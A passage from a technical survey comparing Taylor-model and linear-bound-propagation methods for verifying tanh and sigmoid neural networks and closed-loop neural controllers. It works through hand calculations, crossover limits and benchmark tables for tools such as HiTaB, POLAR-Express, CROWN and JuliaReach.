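Order 2 gives the smallest bound on a small enough ball, provided λ is below L₁. If the limit for order 2 is the larger of the two, order 1 never gives the smallest bound. HiTaB computes all three bounds and takes the smallest. This adds almost no work, because the second-order bound already requires nearly all the quantities used in the others.

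### A crossover by hand

The function f(x) = 2 tanh(x/2) − tanh(x), the negative of the two-neuron network from the earlier example, shows all three cases. At m = 1, its slope is 0.366 and its second derivative 0.276. The first three derivatives of tanh are at most 1, 0.770 and 2 in absolute value. Adding up the two neurons' contributions gives

L₀ = 2 · ½ + 1 = 2,

L₁ = 0.770 · (2 · ¼ + 1) = 1.155,

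L₂ = 2 · (2 · ⅛ + 1) = 2.5.

Order 2 should therefore give a tighter bound than order 1 up to ε = 3(1.155 − 0.276)/2.5 = 1.05, and order 1 should give a tighter bound than order 0 up to ε = 2(2 − 0.366)/1.155 = 2.83. The table gives the bounds on how far f can rise above f(1).

| ε | True rise | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0379 | 0.200 | 0.0424 | **0.0384** |
| 0.5 | 0.203 | 1.00 | 0.328 | **0.270** |
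| 1.5 | 0.547 | 3.00 | **1.85** | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.766 | **6.00** | 6.30 | 13.6 |

At ε = 3, even the best of the three is almost eight times too large. Interval arithmetic gives 2.73 because it accounts for tanh leveling off, while L₀ uses the steepest slope everywhere.

The constants also hold for every x, which makes them loose on a small interval. For ε = 0.5, using the third derivatives on the neurons' actual ranges reduces L₂ from 2.5 to 1.05 and the second-order bound from 0.270 to 0.240. Sharifi and Fazlyab do limit their slopes and curvatures to the input set. HiTaB's algorithm computes its constants once, before splitting the set, and reuses them for every part.

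In most verification problems, the input set is a box, not a ball. For a network with n inputs, a cube of half-width ε fits in a ball of radius ε√n, so the cubic term becomes L₂n^(3/2)ε³/6. With six inputs, this term is 14.7 times as large as for a ball of radius ε. The value of ε below which order 2 beats order 1 shrinks by a factor of √n.

### What depth does to the constants

To compute L₂, Entesari and Fazlyab go through the network layer by layer. For the outputs of the previous layer, let S be a bound on their slope, C a bound on how fast that slope changes, Cᵢ the same for neuron i alone, and Tᵢ a bound on how fast neuron i's Hessian changes. For a tanh neuron with incoming weights w₁, w₂, … and weight vector length ‖w‖, the new bound is

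T = 2‖w‖³S³ + 2 · 0.770‖w‖²SC + Σ (0.770‖w‖|wᵢ|SCᵢ + |wᵢ|Tᵢ).

With a single input, this is the chain rule for third derivatives,

(σ(h))‴ = σ‴(h)h′³ + 3σ″(h)h′h″ + σ′(h)h‴,

with an upper bound in place of every factor. In the last step, HiTaB treats the final hidden layer and the output weights as one function, which gives a tighter constant than handling them separately.

In the chain of tanh neurons with weight 2, the constants grow as follows. The last column gives the largest ε for which order 2 beats order 1 around the midpoint 0, where λ is 0.

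| Neurons in the chain | L₀ | L₁ | L₂ | Limit for order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.08 | 16 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.5 | 217 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 8 | 86.2 | 2,140 | 0.12 |

Each further neuron roughly halves the range on which the second-order bound is worth using. Most of the growth in L₂ reflects growth in the third derivatives themselves. At 0, the third derivatives of the three functions are −16, −160 and −1,344, so L₂ exceeds their absolute values by at most 60%. In wide layers, the recursion also overestimates because it adds absolute values, which ignores cancellation between neurons.

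A second-order expansion of the whole network has 28 coefficients for six inputs, whether the network has two layers or twenty. Depth does affect the constants, and when they are larger, the program has to split the input set into smaller pieces.

Sharifi and Fazlyab measured this effect on random tanh networks with two inputs between −1 and 1. Their program kept splitting the set until the upper and lower bounds it computed differed by less than 0.01. The table gives the times in seconds. The layerwise Taylor model in the table is Verisig 2.0's method.

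| Hidden layers | Layerwise Taylor model | First-order expansion with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 47.5 |

The expansion of the whole network gave tight sets at every depth, but with three hidden layers it took about 365 times as long as the layerwise method. The times aren't directly comparable, because the whole-network program can use splitting to reach any chosen tolerance, while the layerwise method ran once and returned the bound it found.

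### The quadrotor experiment

Entesari and Fazlyab tested HiTaB on a linear model of a quadrotor with six state variables. The controller is a tanh network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs. It imitates a conventional controller that steers the quadrotor to the origin around two spherical obstacles. HiTaB bounds the reachable states over ten steps of 0.1 seconds each.

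At each step, the method bounds the next state in several directions. The function it expands includes the physical system's linear part, so the state and the controller's response to it can cancel. Together, the bounds form a rotated box, which is the starting set for the next step. Because each step starts from only this box, the method, unlike POLAR or *ReachNN*, doesn't track how later states depend on the initial one.

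Sharifi and Fazlyab had used the same setup for their first-order method. The first four rows of the table are from their study, and the last two are from Entesari and Fazlyab. "Parts" is the number of pieces the program split the sets into, and times are in seconds.

| Bound | How the constants were computed | Parts, tolerance 0.01 | Time | Parts, tolerance 0.001 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
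| Order 0 | semidefinite program | 4,890,000 | 679 | – | – |
| Order 1 | product of norms | 1,670,000 | 711 | 2,300,000 | 954 |
| Order 1 | loop transformation | 930,000 | 375 | 1,700,000 | 663 |
| Order 1 | semidefinite program | 460,000 | 181 | 1,100,000 | 455 |
| Order 1 | loop transformation | 908,000 | 320 | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| HiTaB | loop transformation | 119,700 | 109 | 434,800 | 531 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, HiTaB needed 7.6 times fewer parts than the first-order method and finished about three times faster. At 0.001, it still needed 3.7 times fewer parts, but it saved only 24 seconds out of 555, which is less than the standard deviation over ten runs.

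The reason is that HiTaB does more work on each part. It forms the full Hessian by automatic differentiation and computes its largest eigenvalue, while the first-order method only needs the gradient. At the finer tolerance, dividing the times by the number of parts gives about 0.34 milliseconds per part for the first-order method and 1.22 for HiTaB. HiTaB thus took 3.6 times as long per part, which cancelled almost all of the gain. At the coarser tolerance, the ratio was only 2.6. The implementation runs on a CPU, and Entesari and Fazlyab expect a GPU version to be much faster.

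The finer tolerance reduced HiTaB's advantage in the number of parts, which is odd because Entesari and Fazlyab say that second-order information helps most on small parts. The program bounds the linear and quadratic terms separately, and replaces the quadratic term's maximum over the box with n times the largest eigenvalue. With several inputs, the overestimate then generally shrinks only as the square of the box's width, as it does for the first-order bound. This is the range bounding problem that Neumaier described for Taylor models. It could explain why the advantage didn't grow at the finer tolerance, but not why it shrank.

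Better constants can reduce running time as much as a higher order. With constants from a semidefinite program, a slower but more precise optimization method, the first-order expansion took 455 seconds at the finer tolerance, less than HiTaB's 531. Computing the constants took only 7.5 of those seconds. The two studies probably used different computers, but the hardware doesn't explain the difference, because the 2026 times are shorter on the version that both tested. Nobody has yet combined such constants with the second-order bound. Entesari and Fazlyab compared HiTaB only with the first-order method, not with layerwise Taylor models or linear bound propagation.

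## Taylor models against linear bound propagation

How much accuracy linear bound propagation loses by ignoring curvature depends first on how closely two straight lines can enclose a sigmoid or tanh.

### Two lines around an S-shaped curve

For positive arguments, tanh bends downwards. On a range [l, u] with l ≥ 0, the chord between the endpoints therefore lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. On a range with u ≤ 0, the chord lies above and the tangents lie below. If the range has 0 in its interior, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point d > 0 where

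tanh(d) − tanh(l) = tanh′(d) · (d − l).

A program can find d by bisection. If d would lie beyond u, the chord is above the whole curve and serves as the upper line. The same construction, starting at the right end, gives the lower line. The sigmoid has the same shape, so the same rules apply. CROWN, the form of linear bound propagation in DiffReach, uses lines of this kind.

These lines can be much closer together than DeepZ's. On [0.25, 0.75], the chord of tanh and the tangent parallel to it are 0.022 apart, while DeepZ's two lines are 0.092 apart. On [−2, 2], the lines are 0.582x ± 0.199 and touch the curve at x = ±0.77, while DeepZ's lines have an offset of ±0.82. On any range centred at 0, this construction gives the narrowest parallel pair, which gave the tightest linear bound in the hand calculation with two neurons.

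The table compares their error for tanh, which is half the gap between the lines, with the largest errors of two cubic polynomials.

| Pre-activation range | Two lines | Taylor, order 3 | Chebyshev, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 0.0013 | 0.00013 | 0.000016 |
| ±0.5 | 0.0093 | 0.0038 | 0.00043 |
| ±1 | 0.055 | 0.095 | 0.0083 |
| ±2 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.07 |

On ±0.25, the Taylor cubic is ten times as accurate as the lines, but on ±2 the lines are eight times as accurate as the Taylor cubic. The lines are slightly more accurate than POLAR's cubic Bernstein polynomial on all four ranges. The Chebyshev cubic has the smallest error on every range, but its advantage over the lines falls from a factor of 80 to a factor of 3 as the range widens. On wide ranges, then, most of a cubic Taylor model's error comes from expanding at a point, and a line fitted to the whole range avoids that error.

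### Choosing the slopes

When the input range lies on one side of 0, the tangent can touch the curve at any point in the range, and the best point depends on the quantity being bounded. For example, x − tanh(x) runs from 0 to 1.036 for x in [0, 2]. Bounding it from below requires a line above tanh. The tangent at the midpoint gives a lower bound of −0.34, while the tangent at 0, y = x, gives the exact minimum, 0. For an upper bound on tanh(x) itself, y = x gives 2, while the tangent at x = 2 gives the exact maximum, 0.964.

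The verifier α,β-CROWN treats such choices as parameters, written α, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the final bound stops improving. Every setting of α gives a valid pair of lines, so the bound is guaranteed whenever the program stops. A Taylor model has no comparable parameters to adjust, because its expansion point fixes all its coefficients.

If the optimized bound is still too loose, the program can split the range of a hidden neuron and bound the output y separately on each part. In the part with z ≥ 0, y is at least y − βz for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on y − βz over the whole input box is also a lower bound on y for that part. The β in the tool's name stands for these multipliers, which the program optimizes along with the slopes.

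Splitting a ReLU at 0 removes that neuron's approximation error, since each half is straight, but a tanh neuron stays curved however often the program splits it. On [−2, 2], splitting at 0 and using a chord and a parallel tangent in each half only reduces the error from 0.199 to 0.141. Splitting into four equal parts reduces it to at most 0.041. GenBaB, a 2025 extension of this approach to general nonlinear functions, therefore chooses the splitting point by how much it tightens the lines, instead of always splitting at 0. The number of cases can still double with every neuron the program splits.

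### What linear bounds cost

CROWN needs a range for every pre-activation before it can draw the lines. To get the ranges for one layer, it carries that layer's weights back to the input, with one matrix product per earlier layer, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper. Each layer starts its own backward pass, so the number of matrix products grows with the square of the depth. A product of two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications.

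For the hidden layers of the six-input attitude controller, linear bound propagation takes about 0.6 million multiplications. POLAR's cubic Taylor models take about 0.9 million, plus 0.3 million for the symbolic remainders. With so few inputs, POLAR therefore needs only about twice as many multiplications. α,β-CROWN needs more than POLAR if it repeats its passes for even a few rounds of slope optimization.

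Depth and width also don't separate the two methods much, because POLAR's symbolic remainders require matrix products of the same size, and the number of these products also grows with the square of the depth. The methods differ mainly in how they scale with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs instead of six, the backward passes take about 13 million multiplications for the whole network, while a single neuron's full cubic polynomial would have 81 million coefficients. GPUs also compute matrix products efficiently, so linear bounds are faster in practice than expected from the multiplication count alone.

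In a closed loop, the network accounts for only part of the running time, and its share varies by task. When Wang and colleagues ran POLAR-Express on the spacecraft docking task with twelve threads, it spent 15.8 seconds on the network and 29.7 on the physical system, so replacing the polynomials with a faster method would have saved at most about a third of the time. For the attitude controller, the network took 8.0 of 8.6 seconds.

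### Seven tools on closed loops

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other ways of verifying a neural controller. For linear bounds, they built their own baseline by combining α,β-CROWN with Flow*, the Taylor model solver for differential equations. At each control step, α,β-CROWN computes an interval for the controller's output, and Flow* uses that interval as the input to the physical system. The baseline represents methods that pass only ranges between the controller and the physical system.

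They tuned every tool for each system, trying to get reachable sets of similar size, then compared running times. Seventeen of the controllers have only sigmoid or tanh activations. The table shows for how many of these each tool proved or disproved the property. The other columns give times in seconds for a cruise controller with three layers of 20 neurons, a docking controller with two layers of 64, and the attitude controller. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 used several threads.

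| Tool | Settled, of 17 | Cruise control | Docking | Attitude control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 17 | 2.8 | 46 | 8.6 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 13 | 1,980 | unknown | unknown |
| CORA | 13 | 3.7 | 34 | 1.9 |
| RINO | 12 | 10 | crashed | 121 |
| JuliaReach | 10 | unknown | 37 | 20 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 2 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NNV | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

α,β-CROWN with Flow* settled only two cases, both with controllers of the system B4 that miss their goal. It proved no property, even on systems with two state variables and 40 hidden neurons. On a quadrotor that switches between modes, it ran for three hours without a result, while POLAR-Express proved the property in 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 in 16 minutes.

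Only POLAR-Express succeeded on the hardest system, a quadrotor with twelve state variables, and it took 529 seconds. Verisig 2.0 failed in the first control step after five hours. NNV failed after one step, and α,β-CROWN with Flow* failed after three. JuliaReach completed 25 steps before its sets grew too large, and RINO stopped with a division by zero.

CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, was faster than POLAR-Express on docking and attitude control. However, Wang and colleagues found that CORA's sets for the twelve-variable quadrotor failed to contain simulated trajectories, so they were not valid enclosures. One of CORA's 13 results, on B5, is also doubtful because both its sets and its simulations differed from those of the other tools. JuliaReach's times may be inflated because Wang and colleagues timed its first run, when Julia compiles the code. Compilation could explain why most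 of JuliaReach's times fall between 17 and 21 seconds whatever the system, though Wang and colleagues attribute them mostly to memory allocation.

### Loose network bounds or a lost connection

α,β-CROWN with Flow* may have gone wrong because α,β-CROWN's bounds on the network were too loose, or because the combination lost the dependence of the control on the state.

A plant with one state shows how much the connection between state and control matters. Let the next state be x − u, where the controller computes u = tanh(x), and start from x in [0, 2]. The true range of the state shrinks to [0, 1.04] after one step and [0, 0.26] after two, so the controller is steering the state to 0. If a program computes the range of u and passes only that range to the plant, the computed range of the state grows instead. At the first step, u lies in [0, 0.964], which gives a computed range of [−0.96, 2]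 for the next state. At the second step, u lies in [−0.75, 0.96], and the computed range becomes [−1.93, 2.75].

The ranges for u in this calculation are the tightest possible for the given state ranges, so a better network verifier would not help. The bounds are loose because the calculation allows a large state to occur with a small control, a combination the controller never produces.

Linear bounds can preserve the dependence of u = tanh(x) on x. On [0, 2], tanh(x) lies between 0.482x and x, so x − u lies between 0 and 0.518x. That gives [0, 1.04], the exact range, and the same calculation is exact at the second step. In this example, the bounds are tight because they track how u depends on x, and modelling the curvature of tanh would not improve them.

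Wang and colleagues offer the same explanation for their results. They say that methods that bound only the network's range can give large errors in a closed loop even when those bounds are relatively tight. They describe α,β-CROWN as quite efficient and attribute the long running times to wide sets, which slow down the later steps. But they did not test the explanation by giving Flow* the linear functions that α,β-CROWN had already computed, which would have kept the connection and changed nothing else.

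Their grouping of the tools doesn't resolve this either. They put CORA, RINO and JuliaReach in the same class as α,β-CROWN with Flow*, as tools that enclose ranges rather than functions of the initial state. Yet these three each settled between 10 and 13 of the smooth controllers, while α,β-CROWN with Flow* settled two. Tools within the class clearly differ a lot in what they lose at the boundary between network and plant.

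### Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the plant

JuliaReach's method is the most informative of the three because it uses no polynomials inside the network. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes the method. The plant solver uses Taylor models, and the program propagates zonotopes through the controller's layers with algorithms such as DeepZ's. The difficulty is converting between Taylor models and zonotopes at every control step without losing too much precision.

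To convert a Taylor model into a zonotope, the program keeps the constant and linear terms exactly and puts a box around everything else. Schilling and colleagues give the example

p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²,

p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²,

with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Each quadratic term lies in [0, 0.6], which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope therefore has centre (2, 1.5), keeps the four linear coefficients, and adds an independent ±0.3 in each coordinate. The network thus receives a tilted set and not the much larger box around it.

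A zonotope that consists of a linear part plus a box also converts back to a Taylor model exactly. The linear part becomes the polynomial, and the box becomes the remainder interval. Zonotopes with more independent directions generally have no exact counterpart, so the program must first enclose them in a zonotope of this form.

The second idea of Schilling and colleagues is to convert only the controller's output. The state keeps the Taylor model it had at the end of the previous step, and the program replaces only the part that describes the control inputs. Simply chaining two tools would rebuild the whole Taylor model from the converted set at every control step and lose the curvature and most of the dependencies each time.

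This preserves the dependencies among the state variables. It preserves less of the dependency between state and control, because the new Taylor model of the control inputs has one variable per control input and doesn't use the state's variables. With a single control input, the zonotope is an interval. On the example with x − tanh(x), the method would apparently give the same growing sets as plain intervals. In a physical system with short control periods, each control value changes the state only a little before the next one replaces it, so the loss per step is smaller.

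Even so, JuliaReach settled eight smooth controllers on which α,β-CROWN with Flow* failed: both controllers of B1, B3 and B6, the docking controller and the attitude controller. DeepZ's lines are usually looser than the ones α,β-CROWN chooses, so tighter network bounds can't explain this. The more likely reasons are that JuliaReach passes a tilted set to the network and keeps the state's Taylor model between steps. The plant solvers also differ, and Wang and colleagues know their own tool better than the others, so the comparison is only suggestive.

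These eight results also show that bounding a controller with two or three hidden layers often doesn't require polynomials inside the network. Wang and colleagues found JuliaReach's sets too wide on B2, B5, the cruise controller and the quadrotor with twelve variables. POLAR-Express succeeded on all four, but it both uses polynomials in the network and keeps the connection between state and control, so its success doesn't show which of the two was necessary.

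Schilling and colleagues report that their implementation was the first to analyse every benchmark problem in the neural-controller category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in which developers run their tools on shared problems. These problems can be too easy to reveal differences between methods. For example, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions of Xie and Alanwar's program both proved the published properties.

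### Linear bounds that keep the connection

DiffReach comes closer to the missing experiment because it keeps CROWN's result as a linear function of the same variables used to express the state. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools such as CROWN-Reach, which combined CROWN with Flow* in 2024, typically convert the state to intervals first.

DiffReach followed quadrotors with neural controllers over many steps, which α,β-CROWN with Flow* could not do in the seven-tool comparison. The two tests used different models, controllers and initial sets, though, and Shen and Chou trained some of their controllers to have small reachable sets. Their results show that linear bounds can work in a closed loop, but not how much of the improvement comes from keeping the connection.

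Linear models also make splitting fast on a GPU. In one test by Shen and Chou, splitting the initial set into eight parts cut the volume of the reachable sets from 91.9 to 27.6. The time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds because the GPU processed the parts together. To be worth using there, a higher-order Taylor model would have to tighten the bounds by a similar amount for a similar increase in time.

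### Lines and polynomials in the same program

When a network is analyzed on its own, no plant combines its output with the state, so the connection between the two no longer matters. The comparison then depends on how well each method tracks the network's inputs through the layers. One small test by Xie and Alanwar compares linear and higher-degree polynomials in the same program.

The test uses softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Three scores are centred at 1.5, 0 and −1, each uncertain by ±r, and the task is to find the largest r for which the first class provably keeps the highest probability. The exact answer is 0.75, because at that r the first two scores can be equal.

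| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.614 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.622 |
| 8 | 0.612 | 0.613 |

Interval arithmetic reaches 0.456. A Chebyshev line reaches 0.614, slightly more than either polynomial of degree 8. The best result, 0.654, comes from a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 2. Higher degrees don't help because the program truncates its polynomials at total degree 3, and a higher-degree expansion produces more terms to discard.

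Comparing the scores directly also gives the exact answer, because the largest probability always belongs to the largest score. It is enough to bound the difference between the first two scores. That difference is linear and is at least 1.5 − 2r, which is positive for every r below 0.75. Verifiers based on linear bounds normally check classifiers this way and leave softmax out.

Higher degrees did help when the whole set of possible probabilities mattered. In another test of softmax, with error bounds that were measured rather than guaranteed, Xie and Alanwar compared the area of the computed set with the true area. Lines gave a set with 6.3 times the true area, compared with 3.6 times for Taylor polynomials of degree 8 and 1.3 times for Chebyshev polynomials of degree 8. On a trained classifier with three classes, they asked how uncertain the scores could be while the winning probability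 stayed above 0.5. At equal degree, Chebyshev polynomials allowed 1.23 times as much uncertainty as Taylor polynomials.

### Tanh classifiers with up to six hidden layers

The larger tests compare Chebyshev and Taylor polynomials with interval arithmetic, but not with CROWN. On random layers of 16 tanh neurons, the Taylor bounds were 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev bounds when the pre-activations had half-width 0.5. The ratio rose to 3.1 at half-width 2 and to 46 at half-width 6. Xie and Alanwar switched off a common safeguard that replaces a neuron's bound with its exact range when the polynomial's bound is wider. The safeguard would remove much of the difference in a single layer, but the exact range doesn't carry the neuron's dependence on the inputs into the next layer.

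The difference was also much smaller in deeper networks. After two to four layers, the Taylor bounds were about 1.3 times as wide as the Chebyshev bounds. The Chebyshev bounds were 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as the true range, and the Taylor bounds were 1.7 to 2.1 times as wide.

Xie and Alanwar then trained tanh classifiers with 200 neurons per layer to tell apart the three arms of a spiral in the plane. For each point on a grid, they used polynomials of degree 4 to try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box of half-width ε around the point. The table gives the share of the plane where the proof failed.

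| Hidden layers | ε | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 19.1% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 35.9% | 31.2% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 58.0% | 52.0% |

Some failures are unavoidable because a box that crosses the boundary between two arms contains points with different answers. The Chebyshev polynomials gained about one percentage point on the smaller boxes and up to seven on the larger ones. On much smaller boxes, every neuron stays in its nearly linear range and the two kinds of polynomial agree to eight digits. Raising the Chebyshev degree above 4 changed the shares by about one point.

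Splitting the boxes helped more than changing the polynomial. With three hidden layers and ε = 0.12, cutting each box in two along the better axis reduced the Taylor version's share from 24.7% to 22.1%, below the Chebyshev version's 23.6%. Cutting each box in four reduced it to 20.8%. The first cut doubles the work. A linear method could also split the boxes and, as DiffReach shows, might process the parts with little extra time.

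Xie and Alanwar also tried a technique related to preconditioning on these networks, rotating the error terms that the program merges to save memory. It never tightened the bounds, and on an overtrained network it made the result up to 14 percentage points worse. Each tanh neuron adds its error along its own axis, so an axis-aligned box fits these errors exactly, while a rotated box has to be larger. The arithmetic for Verisig 2.0 led to a similar conclusion.

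### Handwritten digits

The largest network in these tests classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel greyscale images. It has six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons and an accuracy of 97.1%. Xie and Alanwar varied only the brightness of the whole image, by up to ±0.30, and its contrast, by up to ±30%, so every pixel depends on the same two variables. A full polynomial of degree 4 then has only 15 terms per neuron.

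For each of 60 test digits, the program searched for the largest fraction of these changes over which the answer provably stays the same. Interval arithmetic proved nothing for any digit at any fraction tried. Chebyshev polynomials proved a larger fraction than Taylor polynomials for all 60, but only by 12% on average. Varying the contrast alone never changes the classifier's answer on these digits. Chebyshev polynomials proved this over the full range for 58 of them and Taylor polynomials for 52.

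The failure of interval arithmetic shows the importance of tracking the two shared variables through six layers, but linear bounds track shared variables too. If the pixels depend linearly on brightness and contrast, one extra layer in front of the network can compute them from the two settings, and CROWN can then bound the output by linear functions of those settings. Xie and Alanwar did not test CROWN this way, so their experiment shows that polynomials can handle such a network, but not that they are needed.

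When pixels can change independently, linear bounds have a clear advantage because Taylor models need many polynomial terms. Xie and Alanwar note that their representation would need a sparser form, and Shen and Chou say that α,β-CROWN performs strongly on large networks.

### Which approach the evidence favours

The networks in these comparisons differ greatly in size. In closed loops, Taylor models have handled controllers with up to twelve inputs and up to three hidden layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 200. DiffReach's largest network, which models a system's motion, has three layers of 96 neurons. For single networks, the polynomial methods have handled up to six layers of 200 neurons, but with only two varying inputs.

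None of the three experimental studies compares the approaches on equal terms. Wang and colleagues connected α,β-CROWN to the plant only through intervals, Shen and Chou ran no higher-order Taylor model, and Xie and Alanwar ran no CROWN bounds on their classifiers. The table is therefore an interpretation of partial evidence. In it, "Inputs" means the number of quantities that vary independently.

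| Inputs | Box width | Hidden layers | Loop | Favoured approach | Weak point of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | narrow | 2 or 3 | closed | Taylor models through network and plant | linear bounds tested only with the connection to the state cut |
| dozens | narrow | 2 or 3 | closed | linear bounds kept as functions of the state | rests on cost; no higher-order tool tested |
| a few | narrow | 1 to 3 | open | either; Taylor models gain more from each split | mostly hand calculation |
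| 2 | wide | 3 to 6 | open | polynomials fitted to the whole range, or well-chosen lines | no direct test of one against the other |
| hundreds or more | any | any | open | linear bound propagation | rests on the number of polynomial terms |
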